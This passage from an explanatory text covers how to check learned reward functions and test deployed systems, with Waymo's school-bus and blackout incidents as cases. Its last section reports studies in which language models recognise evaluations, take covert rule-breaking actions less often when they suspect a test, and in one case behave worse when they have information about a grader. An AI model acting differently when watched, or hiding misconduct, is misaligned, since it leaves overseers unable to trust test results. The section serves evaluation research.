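where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person prefers the first trip and −1 if she prefers the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds. These models matched or beat models trained with the standard loss on three simulated tasks. But once training has maximised the coefficient on a set of comparisons, a high score on that set is no longer an independent check, and the designer needs fresh comparisons.

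### Distances between reward functions

A designer who already has a trusted reward function, as in a benchmark, can compare a new one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward can produce a large difference without changing how policies are ranked, while two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

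Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, deals with this in two steps:

1. It removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A.
2. It calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

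The first step removes a shaping bonus. A bonus that raises the reward for arriving at s′ by γΦ(s′) also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′). The formula multiplies that average by γ before adding it, so the two changes cancel. The correlation is then unaffected by any difference in scale.

Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, which can be adapted to parcel delivery. A robot can leave a parcel in one of three places and receives its reward when it arrives there.

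| Place | True reward | Written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Porch | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbour's house | 1 | 0 |
| Pavement | 0 | 1 |

The best policy under either reward is to use the porch, so a trained robot looks perfect. But at a site where the porch is locked, it leaves the parcel on the pavement. EPIC can reveal this problem before training. If the data cover the three places equally, ρ and the distance are both 0.5. But if the data cover only the porch and the neighbour's house, ρ is 1 and the distance is zero.

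Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K × ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K says how well the coverage distribution matches what agents would do. It must be large enough that, at every time step, the best policy under either reward makes each transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution includes it. If a policy makes a transition that the data leave out, no K is large enough and the guarantee lapses.

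The bound holds for any transition probabilities, which makes it attractive to a designer with many sites, but it is very loose. With 20 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be 1,600. If every reward is 1 or −1, regret can never exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.00008.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that ‖R‖ can be huge even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return, so a small EPIC distance can hide the loss of everything at stake. Their family of distances uses the environment's dynamics. One version replaces each reward with the average, over the next states s′ that action a can lead to, of

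R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V is the value of some fixed policy, such as acting at random, under R. This removes shaping. It also removes differences that average out, such as a bonus for slipping left and an equal penalty for slipping right when both are equally likely. The method then divides by the size of the result and measures the distance.

Skalse and colleagues define a distance d between the written reward and the true one. They use it to bound the most true return that can be lost by switching to a policy that the written reward scores at least as highly. As a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, this maximum loss is at least L × d and at most U × d, for some positive constants L and U. The distance is therefore zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. EPIC has no lower bound of this kind.

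In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC version that uses the same measure of size. But in a larger test, on a simulated arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates put the test rewards in a sensible order, but a designer couldn't have told from a distance of 0.90 whether a reward was acceptable.

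### A distance from one environment, used in another

STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, so a distance calculated for one environment may not hold when the robot moves to another. At the fork with two gates, STARC with the original dynamics would give a distance of zero between the rewards with and without the table of bonuses, although the table changes the robot's behaviour once the turns lead to the opposite gates. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be evaluated, so covering a whole deployment range requires one calculation per environment.

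EPIC avoids this by including transitions that are impossible at the current site but might be possible elsewhere. However, a learned reward model may give meaningless values for transitions unlike those in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of error in EPIC and proposes a distance, DARD, that stays closer to realistic transitions. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD and note that DARD has no proven bound on regret.

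The data can omit most conceivable transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, though an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's distance measure adds further averages to the first step of EPIC to cope with missing transitions. In the paper's tests, it was better at recognising which rewards came from the same agent. The measure makes comparisons more reliable on sparse data, but it can't supply the true reward for a transition nobody has observed.

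Outside benchmarks, the designer usually has no true reward to compare a new reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large set of human judgements. If the stand-in is within a distance of 0.1 of the true reward and the new reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.3 of the true one. But someone still has to establish that the stand-in is that close to the true reward. They also suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. This helps less if all the models learned from data with the same gap.

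### Low error on the training data

The most common way to check a learned reward is to measure its accuracy on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues warn that this check guarantees accuracy only on similar data, and optimising the reward moves the agent away from such data.

A learned reward might overrate one kind of trip by 100 minutes and be right about all the others. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 trips in the data, the average error is only 0.01 minutes, which looks excellent. But a robot that optimises this reward will take the overrated trip every time, unless some other trip is better by more than 100 minutes. Collecting more trips in the same way might not reveal the problem, because only one in 10,000 would be of that kind.

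Low error does limit regret among policies that take each kind of trip at most K times as often as it appears in the data. If the average error in the data is ε, the learned reward for any such policy is off by at most Kε on average. The policy that scores highest under the learned reward therefore loses at most 2Kε compared with the truly best policy in the same group. With ε = 0.01 minutes and K = 5, the loss is at most 0.1 minutes. With K = 10,000, the bound is 200 minutes, which does not rule out the failure above.

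A designer can keep K small by training the policy to stay close to the behaviour in the data, but then the policy can't learn to do much better than that behaviour. At a new site, some trips have no counterpart in the data, so there may be no finite K.

### Questions that certify agreement

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test that any correct robot would pass and any incorrect one would fail. A designer can apply the same test to a reward function before training.

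The test starts from the tester's own reward. For each state, the program takes every best action a and every worse action b, and requires the robot's weights w′ to satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

where Φ(s, a) lists the average discounted feature totals after action a, as in the conditions for a feasible reward set. Each condition keeps one side of a flat boundary, called a half-space. Here the inequality is strict, so a reward of zero everywhere fails. A linear program removes the redundant conditions, and the robot passes if its weights satisfy all the rest.

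Brown and colleagues suggest combining the conditions from a known set of environments. If the tester's w is 0.7, the combined test for the campus and the park needs only two questions, each about a choice between two routes. A robot with w′ = 0.75 answers both correctly.

The certificate is exact if the tester knows her own reward, the robot chooses optimally under its own reward, and both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. The number of questions she needs depends on what the robot can report.

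| The tester can ask for | Questions needed with k features | Exact certificate possible? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | Yes |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k | Yes |
| The values of states and actions | At most k × (d + 1), where d is the most next states that one action can lead to | Yes |
| Choices between two trips | Depends on the boundaries; two in one grid world | Yes |
| The action taken in chosen states | No number is enough | No |

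Actions are weaker evidence because a policy may choose at random and act differently next time. An agent may also choose a right action even though its reward function rates a wrong one equally highly. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which states to ask about. The most accurate was nearly perfect in small grid worlds. Another method needed fewer questions but wrongly approved more bad robots.

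The test is also weaker if the tester can't write down her own reward. In that case, Brown and colleagues build the questions from her choices between pairs of trips. In a driving simulation with a synthetic tester, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed six questions. In a pilot with human choices, accuracy was 72%.

They also prove that two test environments can be enough to certify approximate agreement in every environment with the same states and true reward, whatever the actions, transitions or discount factor. This is useful to a designer whose robot must work in many environments, but it requires a tester who can build any environment and read off the robot's entire policy in each. With 20 states, the tester must read off what the robot does in all 20, in both tests. The guarantee also doesn't cover a site with a new kind of state, such as a flower bed that the original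 description left out.

### What the checks have to cover

The reward that ignored lava would pass all these checks if they covered only dirt and grass. The trajectory alignment coefficient could be 1, the EPIC distance could be zero, and every answer in the verification test could be right.

Adding a single example can change the result substantially. Suppose a person ranks 12 trips in the same order as their returns, and the designer then adds a quick trip through lava. The person ranks it last, but it has the highest return. There are now 66 matching pairs and 12 mismatched ones, so the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.69. Running this check takes very little effort once someone has thought to include lava.

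*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends finding varied trajectories by partly training agents on several reward functions. This requires some of the training the check was meant to avoid, but it can reveal behaviour the designer wouldn't have imagined. In the Hungry Thirsty environment, scores from 12 varied trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. A system deployed at many kinds of site would presumably need more than 12.

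Where the trajectories come from matters as much as how many there are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored the rewards produced by EARS on 500 trajectories, all from an agent learning under the true reward. Such an agent may rarely do the strange things that a faulty reward would encourage, so a faulty reward could still score well.

Recent tests of learned rewards in new environments also leave out much of the deployment range. In 2026, Larian and colleagues used held-out grid worlds and Baur and colleagues changed the dynamics, but both relied on synthetic feedback and kept the task the same. Their results are encouraging for a parcel robot that moves to a similar garden, but they provide much less evidence about whether a reward can be reused for a different task or on a different robot.

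## Testing the trained system across its deployment range

A policy trained on a sound reward function can still fail, so the designer also has to test the policy itself. Suppose the parcel robot is trained and she wants to claim that it fails on fewer than one delivery in 10,000 anywhere in its deployment range. The amount of testing she needs depends on how she chooses the test conditions and what she counts as a failure.

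### Scenarios and coverage

Test engineers usually divide a deployment range into scenario categories, such as "another car cuts in ahead" or "a dog crosses the path". Each category has parameters. For the dog, these could be its speed, its distance from the robot and how wet the ground is. Once every parameter has a value, a simulator can run the scenario.

The simplest coverage measure divides each parameter into a few bins and reports the share of bins, or combinations of bins, that the tests have reached. Ten parameters with three bins each have too many combinations to test them all, but only 405 pairs of bins from different parameters. Each run covers 45 of these pairs, and fewer than 20 well-chosen runs can cover them all. Those runs would expose a failure that always occurs when the grass is wet and the light is poor, but they could miss one that also requires a dog to be present.

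De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose coverage measures for recorded driving data and for the scenarios engineers extract from it. They collected over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from motorway recordings and reached 100% coverage under certain conditions. They leave whether the data and scenarios are complete for later work. Motorway recordings can cover every situation on a motorway list and still omit situations found on other roads, such as a stopped school bus.

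*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a way to find combinations of features that are missing from recorded traffic scenes. Engineers define the features in formal logic and arrange them in a tree, which is used to sort each recorded scene into a class. Any class that is possible under the tree but has no recorded scenes is a missing combination. The method covers only features on the tree, so a designer who forgot lava when writing the reward may well leave it off the tree too.

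Coverage also doesn't measure reliability. A combination counts as covered after one successful run, even if the robot would fail there half the time.

### What a number of clean runs proves

If the robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

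The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to the designer's target of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. One failure in three million runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over the distribution the runs came from. Suppose the designer runs 10,000 random deliveries without a failure, and a dog is present in 0.1% of them. Her bound on the overall failure rate is 0.03%, but only about ten runs included a dog, and ten runs without a failure bound the failure rate with a dog present at only 26%. A robot that hits one in ten of the dogs it meets would have about a 35% chance of getting through those ten runs without a failure.

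To get that bound down to 1%, she would need about 300,000 random deliveries, or 300 in which she deliberately puts a dog in the garden. The second option requires her to think of dogs beforehand. If she wants an overall failure rate, she also has to weight the results by how often dogs really appear.

Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If the 10,000 runs consist of 1,000 in each of ten randomly chosen gardens, they measure performance in those gardens well but sample only ten gardens from the range. The robot could still fail every time in a quarter of the others. Retraining creates a similar problem, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. The designer can count them only if she has reason to think the update didn't affect the behaviour she tested.

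### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its time on easy cases. Falsification searches for a single counterexample instead. An optimiser adjusts the scenario parameters to reduce a safety margin, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person, until it finds a collision or runs out of time. The collision may be unrealistic, though, such as one that requires a dog to run at 80 km/h.

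Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and co-workers developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely failure. A second agent, the tester, learns by reinforcement learning to disturb the policy under test. Its actions might be gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's next step. The method works as follows:

1. Reset the simulator and keep the policy under test fixed.
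2. At each step, let the tester choose a disturbance x, apply it, and let the policy respond.
3. Give the tester a reward of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of that disturbance in normal operation.
4. End the run at a failure or a time limit. If there was no failure, subtract a large penalty, plus an amount that grows with how far the run was from failing.
5. Update the tester and repeat, keeping the failure with the highest total of log p(x).

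If the disturbances are independent, their log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. A crash that takes three one-in-ten disturbances scores −6.9, and one that takes a one-in-a-million gust scores −13.8, so the tester scores higher by finding the first. Because of the large penalty, any failure scores higher than finding no failure.

Searching for failures with a learned tester can give the designer a plausible failure to fix, but not a failure rate. If the search finds nothing, the policy may be safe, or the tester may have learned badly.

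Importance sampling does estimate the rate. The simulator draws conditions from a distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for this by weighting each failure:

failure rate = average of (1 if the run fails, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose sideways gusts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot tips over whenever a gust from the right exceeds 4. This happens about 32 times in a million. Estimating the rate to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 3.2 million ordinary runs. If the simulator instead draws gusts with a mean of 4, the same precision takes about 450 runs, around 7,000 times fewer.

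Now suppose the robot also tips over when a gust from the left exceeds 4, which doubles the true failure rate. The shifted simulator will almost never produce such a gust, so the estimate is half the true rate, with the same small apparent error. Mixing in some draws from other distributions protects against this but requires more runs.

Speedups in realistic simulations vary enormously. Matthew O'Kelly and co-workers reported in 2018 that their method evaluated a driving system 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling. In *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng and co-workers reported speedups of 1,000 to 100,000 times using surrounding traffic trained to behave dangerously at selected moments. The speedup tends to grow as failures become rarer, so a large speedup on one system is a poor guide to the speedup on another.

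### When the test repeats the reward's omission

All these methods need a rule for what counts as a failure. If the lava robot's designer uses her proxy reward as the rule, a quick trip through lava gets an excellent score. A search for low scores will move away from lava, and three million trips through lava would count as three million runs without a failure. The 3/n bound would then be correct for the rate of low proxy scores, which isn't the failure rate she cares about.

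The pass criterion should therefore come from a source other than the reward, such as traffic law, damage reports, complaints, or people who had no part in writing the reward. The designer can also ask people to watch a random sample of runs that passed. If they object to none of 300, she can be 95% confident that they would object to at most about 1% of passing runs. This check could easily miss rare disasters, but it would quickly reveal that a robot regularly drives through flower beds.

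The length of a test also matters. A car must stop for a school bus that is loading children and stay stopped. A test that ends as soon as the car stops would pass a car that drives off two seconds later.

### Proof over a set of environments

Formal verification covers every run that a mathematical model allows, rather than a sample of runs. If the policy has finite memory and each environment has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can combine the policy with an environment and calculate the probability that the policy fails there. Checking 100 environments takes 100 such calculations.

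Finding a single policy that works in every environment is harder. A multi-environment Markov decision process is a set of environments with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them applies throughout a run, and the agent doesn't know which. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, look for a policy that reaches a target with probability 1 in all of them. In their example, an agent must identify its environment after asking up to two questions.

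| Environment | Response to question 1 | Response to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch | switch |
| 2 | stay | switch |
| 3 | stay | stay |

The agent asks question 1. If the response is "switch", it names environment 1; otherwise it asks question 2 and chooses between the other two. It has to remember which environments it has ruled out. In general, a policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. With 100 states and 20 environments, the full model that tracks every possible set of remaining environments has about 2.1 billion states. Van der Vegt and colleagues build only parts of this model, and their program outperformed methods designed for general problems with hidden states.

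Deciding whether such a policy exists takes polynomial time for two environments. For any number of environments, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) shows that guaranteeing safety in every environment is at least as hard.

Sometimes no policy is certain to meet the objective, but some come arbitrarily close to certainty. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example of this, and another in which choosing at random does better in both environments than any fixed choice. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether a policy without memory can satisfy a specification in every environment.

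Recent work also allows for imperfect sensors. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) compute a policy with the best worst-case reward over a finite set of models, which can differ in their sensors and rewards as well as their dynamics. They demonstrate it on extended versions of standard benchmarks. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies the same kind of model for tasks with a limited number of steps.

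A proof about the trained system is reliable only to the extent that the model matches the real environment. Even then, the proven property may be weak. "Reaches the door with probability 1" depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so a robot satisfies it even if it may wait hours at a gate that has a 0.1% chance of opening each minute. The models also keep the environment fixed during a run, so the proof doesn't cover rain that starts when the robot is halfway up the path. A proof for 100 gardens covers another garden only if that garden has the same dynamics as one of the 100.

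A neural network that reads continuous measurements has no finite list of states to check. In 2017, Guy Katz and co-workers introduced Reluplex and used it to prove properties of the advice that experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks give over a range of inputs. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they move after each piece of advice.

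### Learned simulators

Simulators make millions of test runs practical, and developers increasingly train simulators on recordings instead of programming them by hand. In February 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo announced a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar (laser-scanner) data, even for rare events such as tornadoes.

A bound from a simulator applies to the simulated world. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event. Then

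real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

If the real failure rate can exceed the simulated rate by as much as d = 0.001, three million simulated runs without a failure show only that the real rate is below about one in 1,000. Nobody can measure d directly for a whole city, so researchers measure more limited kinds of agreement between the simulator and the real world.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Their video model generates what a two-armed robot's cameras would see as it acts. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The simulator predicted which versions would perform better and which changes to the scene would hurt performance most.

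A simulator that ranks policies correctly helps a designer choose between them, but its predicted failure rates can still be wrong. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in reality and the simulator predicts 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. Also, 1,600 trials are too few to check rare events. If a failure never occurs in them, its real rate could still be nearly 0.2%.

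For traffic, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated road users resemble real ones. Entrants generate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene, and the score reflects how probable the real behaviour is under them. *TrajTok* (2025) reports a score of 0.7852. Even a perfect simulator would score below the maximum of 1 because real drivers are unpredictable. The score is weak evidence of whether simulated drivers do dangerous things as often as real ones, which matters most when estimating a failure rate.

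### Monitors and fallbacks

Test results stop applying when the system leaves the conditions it was tested in, so it needs a way to detect this. Some conditions are easy to check directly. If the parcel robot's range excludes heavy rain, a rain gauge is enough. For conditions nobody listed, a monitor can compare camera images with the training data, or run several networks and check whether their outputs differ. It can also compare predictions with results. If the robot was predicted to move 1 metre but moved 0.7, the ground is probably slippery.

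No such monitor would notice that a new owner cares more about the lawn.

False alarms are a serious problem when trips rarely leave the tested range. Suppose one trip in 1,000 does, and the monitor catches 95% of those trips but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. A million trips then produce 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. If each alarm stops the robot and calls a person, over 90% of the calls are unnecessary, and the person may start to approve them without looking.

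The alarm also has to come early enough for the system to respond. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop. The car must also respond correctly to what it detects. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-vehicle safety regulator, described Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road.

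A self-driving car's usual fallback is to stop or pull over, which is safe on a quiet road but not on a level crossing. The fallback runs mostly when something unexpected has happened, so testing it in ordinary conditions covers the cases where it matters least.

A regulator can also reduce the deployment range. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo in November 2026 to stop driving on the state's freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A range that lists "freeway" as a road type can easily be too broad, because roadworks change what the car has to do on the same road.

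### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars began driving past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted in December. The software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car had stopped or was stopping for a bus, the software could classify it as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on.

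The features had been there for some time, but the behaviour appeared only after a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way. Even an accurate test of the older software at a school bus could have given no warning of this.

A fault in the prediction combined with a fault in the objective, which could put avoiding obstruction ahead of staying stopped. A rulebook is meant to make this kind of error in the order of rules explicit. The recall report describes software features, not a learned reward, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning caused the problem.

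Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. With the update, the cars no longer put avoiding obstruction ahead of staying stopped for a bus.

The violations continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by the end of January, some of them after the recall. Cameras on the buses recorded the incidents, so the district could judge the cars independently of Waymo's software, by the simple criterion of whether a car passed a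 bus while its stop arm was out.

One later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

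The wrong answer was an operational fault. The car may also have had a perception problem, since it had to request an answer. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the district had met in December to review data collection on the buses' light patterns. But changing the priority of two rules couldn't have prevented this incident, because after the answer the car had no basis for applying the rule about buses.

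On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is meant to determine what caused the later incidents, so it is too early to say how many resemble the one in January. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

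When encounters are frequent, it is hard to show through testing that violations will be rare. Waymo's safety chief told a local station that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the number is 3,000, and Waymo tests an update on 3,000 independent encounters without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about one in 1,000. At that rate, the cars would still average three violations a week.

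### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

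Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than usual and the answers took longer, so some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service.

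Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes and says that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March hearing, reports at least 63 manual retrievals and over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though the second figure is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

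*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

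This was mainly an operational failure. Waymo says its cars recognised dead signals in the vast majority of cases, so perception was at most a small part of the problem. The cars' fallback relied on remote assistants, and requests for help rose everywhere at once. Suppose ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute. They can handle 15 requests a minute with hardly any wait, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to be answered. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has per vehicle.

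The objective was arguably at fault too. Waymo says the cars waited until someone answered. That is sensible for one car and a short delay, but blocking an intersection causes more disruption as the wait gets longer and more cars are waiting. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing them is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

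The 7,000 successful crossings are good evidence about how one car handles one dark signal, but much weaker evidence about how a fleet handles a blackout, because they all come from the same event. Even if Waymo had got through this outage without trouble, one trial without a failure would only put an upper bound of 95% on the probability of failure in the next. A company can't wait for dozens of blackouts, so it has to simulate the whole fleet, including the remote staff and the telephone hotline.

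Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert monitors the whole fleet, so it can reveal a problem that looks normal from any single car. Suspending the service was slower to take effect. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

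Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to prove they can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same report, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues for backup remote operations. San Francisco's agencies ask for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them.

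### Language models that recognise a test

Unlike a car, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human baseline.

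A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives better evidence that test awareness affects behaviour. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests.

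A model that recognises tests can have a much lower failure rate in testing than in real use. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Its failure rate is 1% in testing but 5% in real use, if it never suspects a test there. The 3/n rule can also give too low a bound. If the model recognised 9,900 of 10,000 clean tests, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The developer can't simply discard the 9,900, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

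A system doesn't always behave better when it detects a test. In the Anthropic experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, the model behaved worse when it had information about a grader. For that model, a test with a visible grader would overstate the rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations and software projects. They can also try to change the model's internal state. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its code mainly when it identified a task as an evaluation. When they added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, it wrote code as it would in deployment, even if the prompt contained clear signs of an evaluation. The researchers could check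 this because they had chosen how the model's behaviour would differ. A developer testing an ordinary model doesn't know what it would do in deployment, so she has nothing to check the steered behaviour against.
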